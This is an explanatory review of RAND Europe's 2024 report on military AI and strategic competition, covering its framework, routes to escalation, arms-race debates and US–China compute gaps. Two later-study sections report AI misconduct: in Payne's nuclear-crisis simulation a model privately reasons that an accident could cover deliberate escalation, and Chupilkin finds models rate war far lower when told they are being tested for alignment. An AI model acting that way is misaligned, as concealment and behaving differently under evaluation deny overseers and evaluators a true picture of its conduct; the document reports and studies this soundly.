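# RAND Europe's 2024 report "Strategic Competition in the Age of AI"

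## How the study was made and how it sorts risks and opportunities

*Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken et al., 2024) examines how military use of artificial intelligence could help or harm states at the strategic level, which concerns national goals, alliances, deterrence and war or peace rather than single battles (tactical) or campaigns (operational). James Black and ten co-authors wrote it for two UK ministries at RAND Europe, the European arm of the non-profit research organisation RAND. RAND published it on 6 September 2024, and the UK government posted it on its own website on 8 October, labelled "Independent report".

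The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the Defence AI & Autonomy Unit, which sets the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, commissioned the study in March 2024. The UK hoped to lead in responsible military AI and to influence how other countries use it, but most existing research dealt with the tactical level or with non-military subjects such as AI safety. The ministries therefore asked RAND to develop parts of a conceptual framework that later studies could build on, meaning a structured way of listing how military AI could help or hurt a country.

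### Four weeks of evidence

RAND had four weeks for the study, a narrative review in which the researchers summarised the literature by judgement and did not pool its results statistically. RAND's in-house library ran keyword searches and produced a longlist of 1,500 sources, which the team cut to about 200. The researchers took notes from these on the strategic implications of military AI, frameworks for regulating it, national approaches and ways of reducing the risks. They compared nine countries: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They also read about how governments had dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, outer space and climate change.

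The team also drew on seven outside workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries. Some of this material was not entirely external, since Black spoke at two of the seven events, both held before March, and RAND co-hosted a third. He had also testified in both inquiries, on 20 February 2024 for the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024) and on 13 March for the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Implications of the war in Ukraine for UK defence* (2024).

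The researchers also interviewed 54 people by video or phone, for up to an hour each, using a set list of questions with room for follow-ups. Going by the affiliations listed in the annex, 19 were from the UK government and armed forces, 20 from think tanks and universities, 13 from industry and two from bodies linked to NATO and the UN. Six of the 13 from industry worked for Adarga, a British software firm. Only one interviewee, from Google DeepMind, worked at a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The annex does not name 23 of the interviewees, including everyone from the Ministry of Defence's own offices and from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

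Nobody on the list worked for the American, Chinese or Russian government, or for a group campaigning against autonomous weapons. This matters for a study of rivalry because Black and colleagues base their account of Chinese and Russian thinking on published literature and Western specialists. They warn that published statements on military AI mix real plans with bravado.

The two ministries also had several roles at once. They paid for the work, discussed the framework with RAND as it took shape, supplied interviewees and reviewed the draft. RAND's quality reviewers were colleagues of the authors. None of this shows that anyone bent the findings, though "independent" needs reading with it in mind. The authors are frank about the haste, and call their results a basis for further research and nothing definitive. (The haste shows: their closing chapter swaps the contents of chapters 3 and 4.)

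### A complaint about the debate

Black and colleagues think that discussion of military AI concentrates on two extremes. One is lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each time, and the ethical and legal disputes about them. The other is threats to humanity as a whole, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and AI's possible role in nuclear war or in making biological weapons.

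The report accepts that both subjects are important, but argues that focusing on them favours tactics over strategy and risks over opportunities, and overlooks the second- and third-order effects that may matter most in the long run. AI that speeds up procurement, logistics or personnel management attracts no protests, but it could change what an army can do. The report adds that acting responsibly also means adopting military AI fast enough to deter and defeat enemies who use it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons would dispute that emphasis, but the study didn't interview any.

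The complaint about the literature is plausible, but it is an impression, since the team did not count how many of its 1,500 sources dealt with each subject. Black's 2026 book chapter, *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, again sets out to go beyond tactics and autonomous weapons, although its abstract now includes the race for AGI among the strategic subjects.

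### Potential and propensity

The framework starts from the Ministry of Defence's definition of AI as a family of general-purpose technologies, which change many sectors at once, as electricity did. Private firms invent most of these technologies for civilian customers, and they spread quickly, so the report considers military and civilian AI together. A deepfake that damages trust in elections, or automation that shrinks the tax base, can affect a country's defence as much as a new weapon.

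At the national level, "Strategic Competition in the Age of AI" examines how AI changes a state's strategic advantage, a position in which it is more likely than others to achieve its aims in a contest, crisis or conflict. The definition comes from an earlier RAND Europe study for the ministry, *Strategic advantage in a competitive age*, in which Black, Dascalu and colleagues (2023) examined twelve historical cases, from the Congress of Vienna to the Islamic State's takeover of northern Iraq. They split advantage into two parts, potential and propensity. Potential is the state's resources, such as its economy, population and geography. Propensity is the share of those resources that the state turns into results, which depends on how efficient its government is and how dynamic its industry, universities and society are.

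Some invented numbers show why it matters to separate potential from propensity, the share of its potential that a state uses. A state with 100 units of potential that uses 30% of them gets 30. A state with 60 units that uses 60% gets 36 and comes out ahead. If AI raised the larger state's potential to 120, it would only draw level. It could also reach 36 without new resources by raising its propensity from 30% to 36%. A state's results also depend on luck and on what its rivals do, which the authors treat separately as performance. The weaker side also came out ahead in France's war in Algeria, another of the twelve cases, where it overcame a military disadvantage by building political legitimacy.

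The 2024 study's entries under potential cover society, the economy, the "defence enterprise" (the ministry, the forces and their suppliers) and military capability. Some are mundane and convincing, such as the point that the UK ministry has little power over AI suppliers because it buys so small a share of what they sell. Jouan, Palicka and Black made a similar point in RAND Europe's written evidence to the Commons inquiry. They wrote that the ministry has considerably less influence as a customer in AI markets than it does with equipment such as submarines, where it is the only buyer and deals with a single supplier.

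Propensity covers how strategy is made and carried out. AI could sort intelligence, test plans in simulated war games and suggest courses of action planners had not thought of. It could also mislead commanders who trust it too much, and opponents would try to poison its data. The authors doubt that being first will always bring an advantage. Rivals copy civilian AI quickly, as Russian and Ukrainian forces copied each other's use of commercial drones. A lead in classified battle-management software might last longer. The authors also observe that the US and the UK have not won every war they have fought since 1945, although they had better technology in all of them.

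Neither quantity has a unit, and the report measures neither. The reasoning could also be circular. If the only evidence that a state has high propensity is that it did well, then propensity doesn't explain why it did well. The 2023 study partly addresses this by listing seven traits, including effective institutions, national will and a society that learns, which an analyst could look for before the outcome is known. The 2024 report leaves the comparison of actual states to future work.

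### From one state to the whole system

The next part of the framework covers AI's effects on the international system. AI can change which actors are important, for example by making technology firms more powerful. It can strain the institutions and norms that govern relations between states. It can also change how states compete, both for a lead in AI and by using it. This part focuses mainly on strategic stability, a condition in which states face little pressure to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up arms competitively (arms race stability). The report reviews factors that intensify or ease rivalry, such as economic interdependence and shifts of power, and concludes that AI's net effect is uncertain. Many of the experts consulted expected more intense competition, while others hoped that a shared fear of accidents would lead rivals to negotiate.

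The framework then runs along a line from cooperation to war. It begins with alliances, help to partner countries and preparation for emergencies. After these come sub-threshold operations, hostile acts kept below the level of open war, such as sabotage, cyberattack and disinformation. Deterrence, crisis management, conventional war and nuclear war follow, and the line ends with peacebuilding. Three terms from this part recur in the literature on military AI:

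- The offence–defence balance is whether current technology makes attacking easier than defending, or the reverse.
- Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and decides on and orders nuclear use.
- Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.

Finally, the effects differ by type of actor. The authors distinguish between superpowers, middle powers such as the UK, and small states, and between democracies and authoritarian governments. The non-state actors they consider include AI companies, terrorists, criminal gangs, armed proxies and aid agencies.

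All these parts affect one another, which the authors illustrate with two circles they describe as simplified. In the vicious circle, weak growth limits British spending on AI, and authoritarian states pull ahead and use AI for disinformation against British institutions and markets. The resulting turmoil hampers action on climate change, and climate-driven conflict and migration disrupt supply chains, which weakens growth again. In the virtuous circle, AI makes defence more efficient, better deterrence brings stability, and prosperity attracts more investment in technology. The authors don't estimate the strength of any link in either circle, so a reader cannot tell whether AI is the main cause of these effects or a minor one.

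The framework works well as a checklist. It prompts officials worried about autonomous weapons to consider tax revenue and allied data standards too. The authors say forecasts of technical progress are likely to be wrong, so the framework deliberately predicts very little. The same effect can appear in several places (disinformation appears under society, under diplomacy and information, and under sub-threshold operations), so the number of entries on a subject doesn't indicate its importance.

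### The ten priority issues

Governments cannot act on everything, so the team picked ten issues to match with a toolkit of responses. The toolkit includes minilateral deals, which involve only a small group of states, and confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding between rivals through steps such as hotlines, published doctrine and incident reports.

| Part of the framework | Priority issues |
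|---|---|
| National | Economic disruption and economic warfare |
| | Information manipulation, such as deepfakes |
| | Changes to defence productivity, and to the mass and lethality of forces |
| International, by type of actor | Erosion of the rules-based international order and its institutions |
| | AI-enabled repression, and its export |
| | Stronger non-state actors, for example with bioweapons |
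| International, by type of conflict | Changes to the offence–defence balance |
| | Effects on escalation |
| | Effects on nuclear weapons and deterrence |
| Wider trend | AGI and "non-alignment" |

The report uses "non-alignment" to mean that an AI's goals do not match human interests, which is usually called misalignment. The term does not refer to non-aligned countries.

The team graded the possible impact of each issue. A "significant" issue could put a state at a disadvantage in sub-threshold competition, a "severe" one could do so in a conventional war, and a "catastrophic" one could cause catastrophe or threaten human existence. The scale is odd because the lower two grades describe where the harm occurs, not how large it is. A financial collapse caused by sabotage could harm a country more than a disadvantage in a small war.

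In their prose, the authors put four concerns first: information manipulation; non-state actors with new means of destruction; the linked effects of AI on the offence–defence balance, escalation and nuclear deterrence; and AGI. Autonomous weapons, one of the two subjects they think too prominent, are not a separate issue among the ten. The other is catastrophic risk, yet the authors' own examples of it (bioweapons, nuclear escalation and AGI) all fall within the leading four concerns. This somewhat weakens their complaint about its prominence but need not contradict it, since a subject can crowd out others and still deserve its rank.

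The grades also leave out likelihood, which is a bigger problem. Black and colleagues describe two ways of setting priorities, but their table uses neither. When analysts are confident about both probability and impact, they can multiply the two and plan for the outcomes that score worst. When they aren't, they should look for policies that minimise regret across the widest range of plausible futures. Black and colleagues find "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects and think the regret-based approach is more promising to begin with.

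Another invented example shows how much this matters. A ministry can spend its budget on detecting deepfakes, on vaccines, or half on each. If a deepfake crisis comes, the losses are 10 with detection, 40 with vaccines and 15 with the split. If a bioweapon attack comes, the losses are 100, 30 and 45. Regret is the gap between a policy's loss and the smallest loss possible in that future. The largest regret is 70 for detection, 30 for vaccines and 15 for the split, so the split is the cautious choice even though it doesn't give the smallest loss in either future. A ministry that ranked the two dangers by impact alone would put the bioweapon first and buy only vaccines.

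"Strategic Competition in the Age of AI" calls its ranking initial and tentative. It says that a proper analysis, which it did not attempt, was beyond a study this short, and it urges government to carry one out and keep it up to date. The ranking records which issues AI and defence experts found most worrying. That is a fair reason for giving no probabilities, but it also makes the list only as good as the choice of experts. Five of the 20 experts from think tanks and universities came from two organisations that work largely on nuclear risk, BASIC and the European Leadership Network. Interviews in a different month might have produced a different ten issues. RAND's project page nevertheless omits the word "tentative" and introduces the four leading concerns as "the most critical ones".

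## How military AI could turn a crisis into a war

In a crisis, each government has to guess the other's plans from troop movements, threats and diplomatic messages. A wrong guess can start a war that neither side wanted. Black and colleagues worry that military AI will make the guessing harder. They picture two rivals sending each other signals, each with imperfect knowledge of its own aims and weapons and even less knowledge of the other's. On both sides, people work alongside AI. Each government would then have to work out what the rival's leaders want, what their software recommends and how far they trust it.

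The authors describe at least six routes from there to escalation, scattered over their pages on sub-threshold operations, deterrence and war.

### Less time and hidden autonomy

The most familiar route from crisis to war starts with speed. Software can pick out targets and recommend a response faster than a cabinet can meet. If one side's forces move at that pace, the other side's leaders lose the hours they would have used to check a report or phone the rival capital. Governments usually manage a crisis by slowing their forces down to give diplomats time to work, and AI-driven operations could conflict with that practice. A faster and more lethal conventional war could also push the losing side towards weapons of mass destruction.

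A government can feel this pressure even if its rival has automated nothing, because it cannot tell whether the rival has. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show how many decisions a person still makes. Specialists distinguish between a human "in the loop", who approves each action, "on the loop", who can step in to stop one, and "out of the loop", who does neither. Two drones that look identical could differ in this respect. Even a correct assessment can go out of date overnight, since a software update can change how much a system does by itself. Leaders who suspect that a rival has automated its response may therefore act hastily for fear of losing, even if their suspicion is wrong.

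Hidden autonomy is the newer of these two problems. Ballistic missiles cut warning times to half an hour or less decades ago, so governments have had a long time to think about short warnings. Cold War arms control relied on things that inspectors and satellites could count, which is little help with software. Governments also have a reason to keep their systems opaque. Revealing a capability lets a rival work on a countermeasure, although the capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

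### Why a false belief is enough

A third route to war starts when leaders come to believe that attacking now is to their advantage. If AI makes strikes more accurate, a government may fear losing its weapons to a surprise attack and conclude that it must use them first. Black and colleagues stress that this can happen even if the offence–defence balance has not changed, as long as one side believes it has.

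Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would lose 40 units by striking first, 100 by being struck first, and nothing if peace holds. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the chance that the rival attacks, so striking first looks better once that chance exceeds 40%. If the state believes that AI has made the rival's first strike more destructive, raising the loss from being struck first to 160, the threshold falls to 40 divided by 160, or 25%.

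| What the state believes | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | It strikes if it puts the chance of attack above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes no difference | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| AI improves the rival's first strike | 40 | 160 | 25% |
| AI improves both sides' first strikes | 20 | 160 | 12.5% |
| Retaliation is nearly certain | 90 | 100 | 90% |

If both governments put the chance of attack at 30%, they both wait at the first threshold but have a reason to strike at the second, even though neither has built anything new or become more hostile. A government can also reach the second threshold while unsure how much being struck first would cost. If it thinks costs of 100 and 220 are equally likely, the average is 160 and the threshold is still 25%. Uncertainty about a rival's AI can therefore do as much harm as being wrongly certain about it.

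The third row of the table covers another error the 2024 report describes, overrating one's own systems. Leaders may trust hyped weapons that nobody has tested properly, or expect a war between robots to kill few people, and either mistake makes them expect smaller losses from striking first. The calculation is much simpler than a real crisis, in which leaders can also disperse their forces, raise their alert level or negotiate.

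The argument is logically sound, but the evidence that governments would behave this way is weaker. Black and colleagues mention wargames, by RAND and others, in which crises escalated rapidly when players feared that AI would give the enemy a decisive advantage, or that hostile AI would attack vital infrastructure. They don't describe the scenarios, the players or the number of games. Most of their other support comes from interviews and from theoretical writing by specialists such as James Johnson and Michael Horowitz. They give no example of a past crisis in which AI contributed to escalation by any of these routes.

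### Deepfakes and convenient malfunctions

A deepfake, such as a forged recording of an order to attack, could start a confrontation over something that never happened. Even deepfakes that fool no one could do harm, because leaders who know that fakes are circulating may stop trusting genuine intelligence and rely on instinct instead, which is a poor guide to a rival's intentions.

An attacker could also blame a machine for a deliberate strike. Black and colleagues give the example of a drone that hits a critical pipeline. The state responsible could claim that the drone malfunctioned, that its algorithm was biased or that a third party had hacked it. The victim then risks either punishing an accident or leaving an attack unpunished, and allies may disagree about which it was. A state that expects this disagreement has more reason to attack.

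The excuse is plausible because AI systems do fail. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova (2026) warns that complex military AI will have accidents that are hard to tell apart from foreign interference. A government could therefore also mistake its own system's breakdown for an enemy attack.

### Threats to nuclear forces

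The last row of the table shows how a second-strike capability helps keep the peace. When a state knows that its victim will retaliate, striking first would leave it almost as badly off as being struck, so it has little reason to rush into an attack. AI could make retaliation less certain by helping to find nuclear-armed submarines, which are hard to destroy mainly because they are hard to find. As with the offence–defence balance, fear that submarines will be found could raise the risk of war before any are found.

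AI inside nuclear command and control could make errors, fail in unfamiliar conditions or be deliberately manipulated. Black and colleagues say that keeping it out would not remove the danger. AI used in early warning, target identification or damage assessment, or in conventional weapons that can hit nuclear forces, could still make leaders doubt that their own forces would survive.

States with the least secure forces have the most reason to automate retaliation. Some might want a "dead hand", a system that launches after an attack has killed the leadership. It would make retaliation more certain, which should deter a rational enemy. But a false alarm could also trigger it, and there might be nobody able to stop it.

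### Effects that could calm a crisis

Black and colleagues also describe several ways in which AI could make war less likely:

- Better early warning could give leaders more time and fewer false alarms.
- AI could help identify who carried out a covert attack. Combined with commercial satellite images and other open sources, it would let a government publish its proof without exposing its spies. Britain and the United States did something similar in 2022, when they used declassified and open-source intelligence to expose planned Russian "false flag" attacks in Ukraine.
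- Analysis of a rival's leaders, and of who influences them, could correct mistaken fears about their intentions.
- Better missile defence could convince an attacker that a strike would fail.
- AI could help inspectors detect nuclear tests, verify arms control agreements and support the dismantling of weapons.

Attribution is probably the most useful of these because it weakens the malfunction excuse. Several of the others can frighten a rival. A missile shield that cannot stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so the other side may see it as preparation to strike first. Sensors that let an inspector verify a missile's location also help an enemy target it. Verification would require nuclear powers to share sensitive information with states they distrust, as the report acknowledges.

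Whether early warning helps depends on how good the warning is and how leaders use it. A system that detects a launch two minutes sooner gives a president more time to decide how to respond, but a general could use that time to prepare a counterattack.

### AI as an actor

Scholars developed much of classical deterrence theory at RAND in the 1950s and 1960s with human decision-makers in mind. Black and colleagues think the theory needs new assumptions. They quote an earlier work's line that AI "could become an actor, not just a factor", meaning that it could help decide what a state does as well as change what the state can do, such as how accurately it can shoot. To deter such a state, a rival has to influence a team of people and machines, and a threat that frightens a president may have no effect on the software that ranks the president's options. Some AI systems also give different answers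 to the same question, which makes their influence harder to predict.

The report adds that AI agents in past wargames were more aggressive and more tolerant of risk than people, though it says later systems might differ. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, whom RAND interviewed in 2024, has since produced better evidence on this with his own simulation of nuclear crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side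 saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. The mildest move any model made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

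GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. Payne's deadline was the last turn of the game, so it gave a losing model a final chance to win but did not shorten its deliberation. The result therefore does little to support Black and colleagues' fear that leaders will have too few minutes to think. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

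The simulation is closer to the 2024 report in its treatment of accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2 and once because Gemini chose it deliberately. In its private reasoning, Claude noted that its rival did not know about one of its accidents and that this could serve as cover for a deliberate escalation. Here a real accident would be passed off as resolve, the reverse of the malfunction excuse.

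Payne's results also support the idea of AI as an actor, because the same crisis went differently depending on which models were playing. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack within a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. A government trying to predict a rival might need to know which model the rival uses, and even that may not be enough, because a deadline greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

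Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If so, the absence of emotion that some advocates of AI consider an advantage in a crisis could be a serious weakness. But a simpler explanation for much of the escalation is that the game's rules rewarded it. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side with enough territory won, so a model that escalated was partly just playing well. Payne also had no human players under the same rules, so the 95% figure doesn't show that models are more warlike than people. Nor does it estimate how often a real crisis would go nuclear. Because the study covered only 21 games and newer models have since replaced the ones it used, its details deserve less weight than the general finding that behaviour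 varied with the model and the framing.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that framing matters even more than Payne's games suggest. Chupilkin asked 20 models from 13 developers how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to order a full-scale war. The scenarios set each of five conditions, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to low or high, giving 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times with the plain question and ten times with an added sentence saying that it was being tested for alignment with human values, for a total of 12,800 ratings.

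The added sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest influence on the ratings of 17 models with the plain question, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with the added sentence. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths showed no clear overall increase.

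A model could therefore behave more peacefully when a defence ministry tests it before buying it than when officers later use it. Chupilkin's sentence is unusually blunt, and rating something on a scale is very different from handling a crisis in which a rival responds. But the result is a reason for caution about simulations in general, since a model may treat them as games rather than real crises. Neither experiment included the people who would receive a model's advice, so simulations like these can't show whether a tired minister would follow a recommendation to strike, question it or never read it.

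### Does AI favour the attacker?

The first-strike problem depends on whether states believe attackers or defenders have the advantage, so good evidence on the real balance could calm some fears. Black and colleagues call AI's long-term effect on that balance unclear, because each side keeps finding countermeasures to the other's drones and tactics. They also don't know whether AI will help armies manoeuvre or make it so hard to hide and concentrate forces that war becomes a contest of attrition.

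Other RAND researchers have since examined the question in more detail in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026). They divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They advise the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, mission command (in which junior commanders decide for themselves how to achieve a superior's aim) and cyber resilience.

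ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an example from the study in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones. The calculation uses a model from the First World War era, presumably Frederick Lanchester's square law. Under that law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so 300 simple drones match 100 that are each nine times as good.

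None of this clearly favours the attacker. An attacker can use a swarm of cheap drones to begin an invasion, and a defender can use one to stop it. The advice on deception is mildly reassuring, since it implies that AI will not make everything visible, and a state that can still hide its forces has less reason to fear a disarming strike. *Deception and Detection* (2026), an article in *International Security*, argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers in cyber conflict. Mission command could be a problem in a crisis, however, because units that can fight on without orders are harder for political leaders to hold back.

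Kunertova is more sceptical that AI changes the causes of escalation. Her study, which the Atlantic Council carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, used a literature review, interviews, scenarios and a closed workshop in Washington. She concludes that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability beyond familiar cyber risks, although the consequences of an attack grow as forces come to depend on AI. She also concludes that using AI in an attack does not by itself lower the threshold for nuclear use, because governments respond to what was hit, how much damage it did and whether people died.

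Experts at the workshop discussed how they would respond to an AI-enabled mass drone attack on the Baltic region. They turned first to diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, and then to conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought the least likely response was using a nuclear weapon to disable the drones with an electromagnetic pulse, and agreed that doing so over NATO territory would be unacceptable. Kunertova also cites research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, who found that attacks on large drones are less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. Uncrewed weapons might therefore give leaders a way to respond without killing anyone.

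This contradicts the 2024 report less than it first appears to. Kunertova accepts that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for error and miscalculation, which most of RAND's routes to war depend on. Her workshop participants also discussed an attack that had already happened and whose effects they could judge, while the first-strike problem concerns an attack that leaders only expect. The participants were experts in Washington thinking about NATO's response, and Russian leaders may reason differently. Kunertova notes that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use.

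The two studies conflict on secrecy. Kunertova recommends that NATO "deter by ambiguity", showing that it is resilient while hiding how its sensitive AI systems work so that they are harder to attack. But if Black and colleagues are right about hidden autonomy, Russian leaders would also have to guess how much NATO had automated, and in a crisis they might assume the worst.

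## State rivalry, the arms race question and frontier AI

Rivals also tend to assume the worst in peacetime when judging who is ahead in AI. Black and colleagues distinguish between competing *in* AI and competing *through* it. States compete in AI by gathering the researchers, data and computing power ("compute") needed to build it, and through AI by using it, whether for spying, trade, diplomacy or war.

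A state can be good at developing AI but bad at adopting it for military use, or the reverse. Ukraine started from a low base, yet since February 2022 it has brought military AI and autonomous systems into use faster than almost any other country, and it has created a new branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. A country with the world's best laboratories could get less military benefit from AI than Ukraine does if its defence ministry takes ten years to buy new systems.

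### Each side fears it is behind

American, Chinese and Russian authors who write about military AI often warn that their own country is falling behind. Politicians announce ambitious goals to look strong at home, and readers abroad sometimes take them at face value. Black and colleagues report fears that this could create a security dilemma, in which each state arms because it feels unsafe and makes its rivals feel unsafe too. Secret intelligence should give governments a more sober picture, but the RAND authors still see a risk of misperception while relations are tense and rivals have few ways to reassure each other.

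Later evidence only partly fits this. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes an industry less confident than its reputation abroad. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. But a later RAND Europe report, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), found that Chinese official rhetoric is more about economic benefits than winning a race. American officials who assume that Beijing is racing as hard as they are could therefore help start the race they fear. Their assumption has some basis, since China has said it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030.

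### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Some of the experts RAND consulted fear an AI arms race that would raise tensions between the great powers. Others reject the phrase. They point out that the American and Chinese AI industries exchange investment, researchers, algorithms and chips, and they worry that talk of an arms race will help cause one.

Commercial ties are weak evidence against an arms race. Britain and Germany traded heavily while they competed to build battleships before 1914. The ties between the American and Chinese industries have also been loosening. The 2024 report describes a "painful" decoupling, which American export controls have helped to drive.

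The worry about language is more convincing. Negele and colleagues write that whether to race "remains a policy choice and not a law of nature", and a government that thinks it has no choice won't look for alternatives. A race also has a finish line, whereas Black and colleagues describe rivalry between states as an "infinite game" with no agreed rules, no end and no final winner. Much of the money comes from companies that would build these models even if no army wanted them. That makes "arms race" a poor description, but it could make the competition harder to stop, because generals and diplomats don't control it.

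### How long a lead would last

The 2024 report predicts that rivals will copy commercial AI faster than classified systems. It also argues from history that the first army to field a new technology is often not the one that gains most from it, since others learn from its mistakes, find better ways to use the technology or develop countermeasures. The report notes that Western strategists have tended to put more faith in decisive technology than Soviet, Maoist or Iranian strategists, who stressed political will and popular support.

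The line between commercial and classified systems may be less clear than the report suggests. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) have made it easier for states with smaller economies to bring AI into their armed forces. Google, Meta and OpenAI have dropped their earlier bans on military use of their models. If a secret battle-management system depends on a commercial model, a rival may be able to buy or copy much of what makes it effective. The military data and the experience of using the system would remain exclusive.

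### Ethical limits as a handicap

Black and colleagues doubt the common assumption that democracies are at a disadvantage because they put more legal and ethical limits on military AI than authoritarian states do, for several reasons. Authoritarian armies may not use AI very differently in practice. Any advantage from lower standards may not last, since a government needs to show that it uses AI responsibly to keep its legitimacy at home and abroad. Democracies can also respond in other ways, such as attacking the command networks and sensors that an opponent's AI relies on.

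The report is inconsistent about whether "fewer ethical constraints" help authoritarian states get the upper hand in AI. Its vicious circle assumes that they do, but the authors question this assumption elsewhere. They offer no measurements on either side.

In *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, a three-page article in a Royal Air Force publication, Black (2025) argues that if AI is going to be an actor in war, the people who make defence decisions need to study ethics to understand the dilemmas it will bring. That is a good practical reason to take ethics seriously, but it doesn't show whether restraint is a disadvantage on the battlefield.

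Democracies and autocracies differ in more than ethics. Democracies attract more foreign talent, have livelier start-ups and can pool technology with allies. But privacy rules keep some data out of their training sets, and some of their engineers refuse military work, as Google employees did over the Pentagon's Project Maven. China can compel companies to help its army under its policy of military-civil fusion, although Chinese commentators complain of slow progress. Dictators may also be reluctant to rely on software that contradicts the party line. They have fewer doubts about surveillance, which, according to the report, AI is likely to make cheaper and easier to export. China had already sold surveillance platforms without AI to cities in more than 80 countries.

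### The United States and China

The 2024 report says the United States has a substantial lead, based on its talent, capital, chips, universities and companies. It also says that many trends favour China, and its figures are mostly about research. China overtook the United States in AI publications in 2006 and in total citations in 2020, although the average American paper still drew 70% more citations than the average Chinese one.

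Compute is a better guide than counts of papers to who can build and run large models, and the 2026 evidence on compute favours the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public sources to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

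China has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* that its huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap with the US in AI. But that power is only useful if China also has good chips. According to *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and should reach the equivalent of 141,000 by early 2028. Its power capacity would roughly double over that time, while its compute would grow by only about three-quarters.

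Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much available as Huawei in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then, however, Nvidia should get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

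The gap between the two countries looks smaller by other measures than the comparison of two sites suggests. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and more than 24 in China. Capacity in gigawatts doesn't show how good the chips are, and they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. They also place China at the frontier in models, citing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which anyone can download.

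China has stayed much closer to the United States in models than in hardware, which supports the view that a lead in commercial AI is hard to keep. Hardware still matters for competition through AI, because compute limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once. A country that wants to use AI throughout its government, economy and armed forces needs a great deal of compute.

### Middle powers and small states

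"Strategic Competition in the Age of AI" describes middle powers as too small to develop every kind of AI but large enough to want a say in how others use it. They might act as brokers between the United States and China, or specialise. They also risk having to choose between incompatible American and Chinese systems, or to accept rules the two superpowers agree without them. The UK faces the further danger that competition with China will draw American attention and weapons design towards the Pacific, when Britain is more worried about a land war with Russia.

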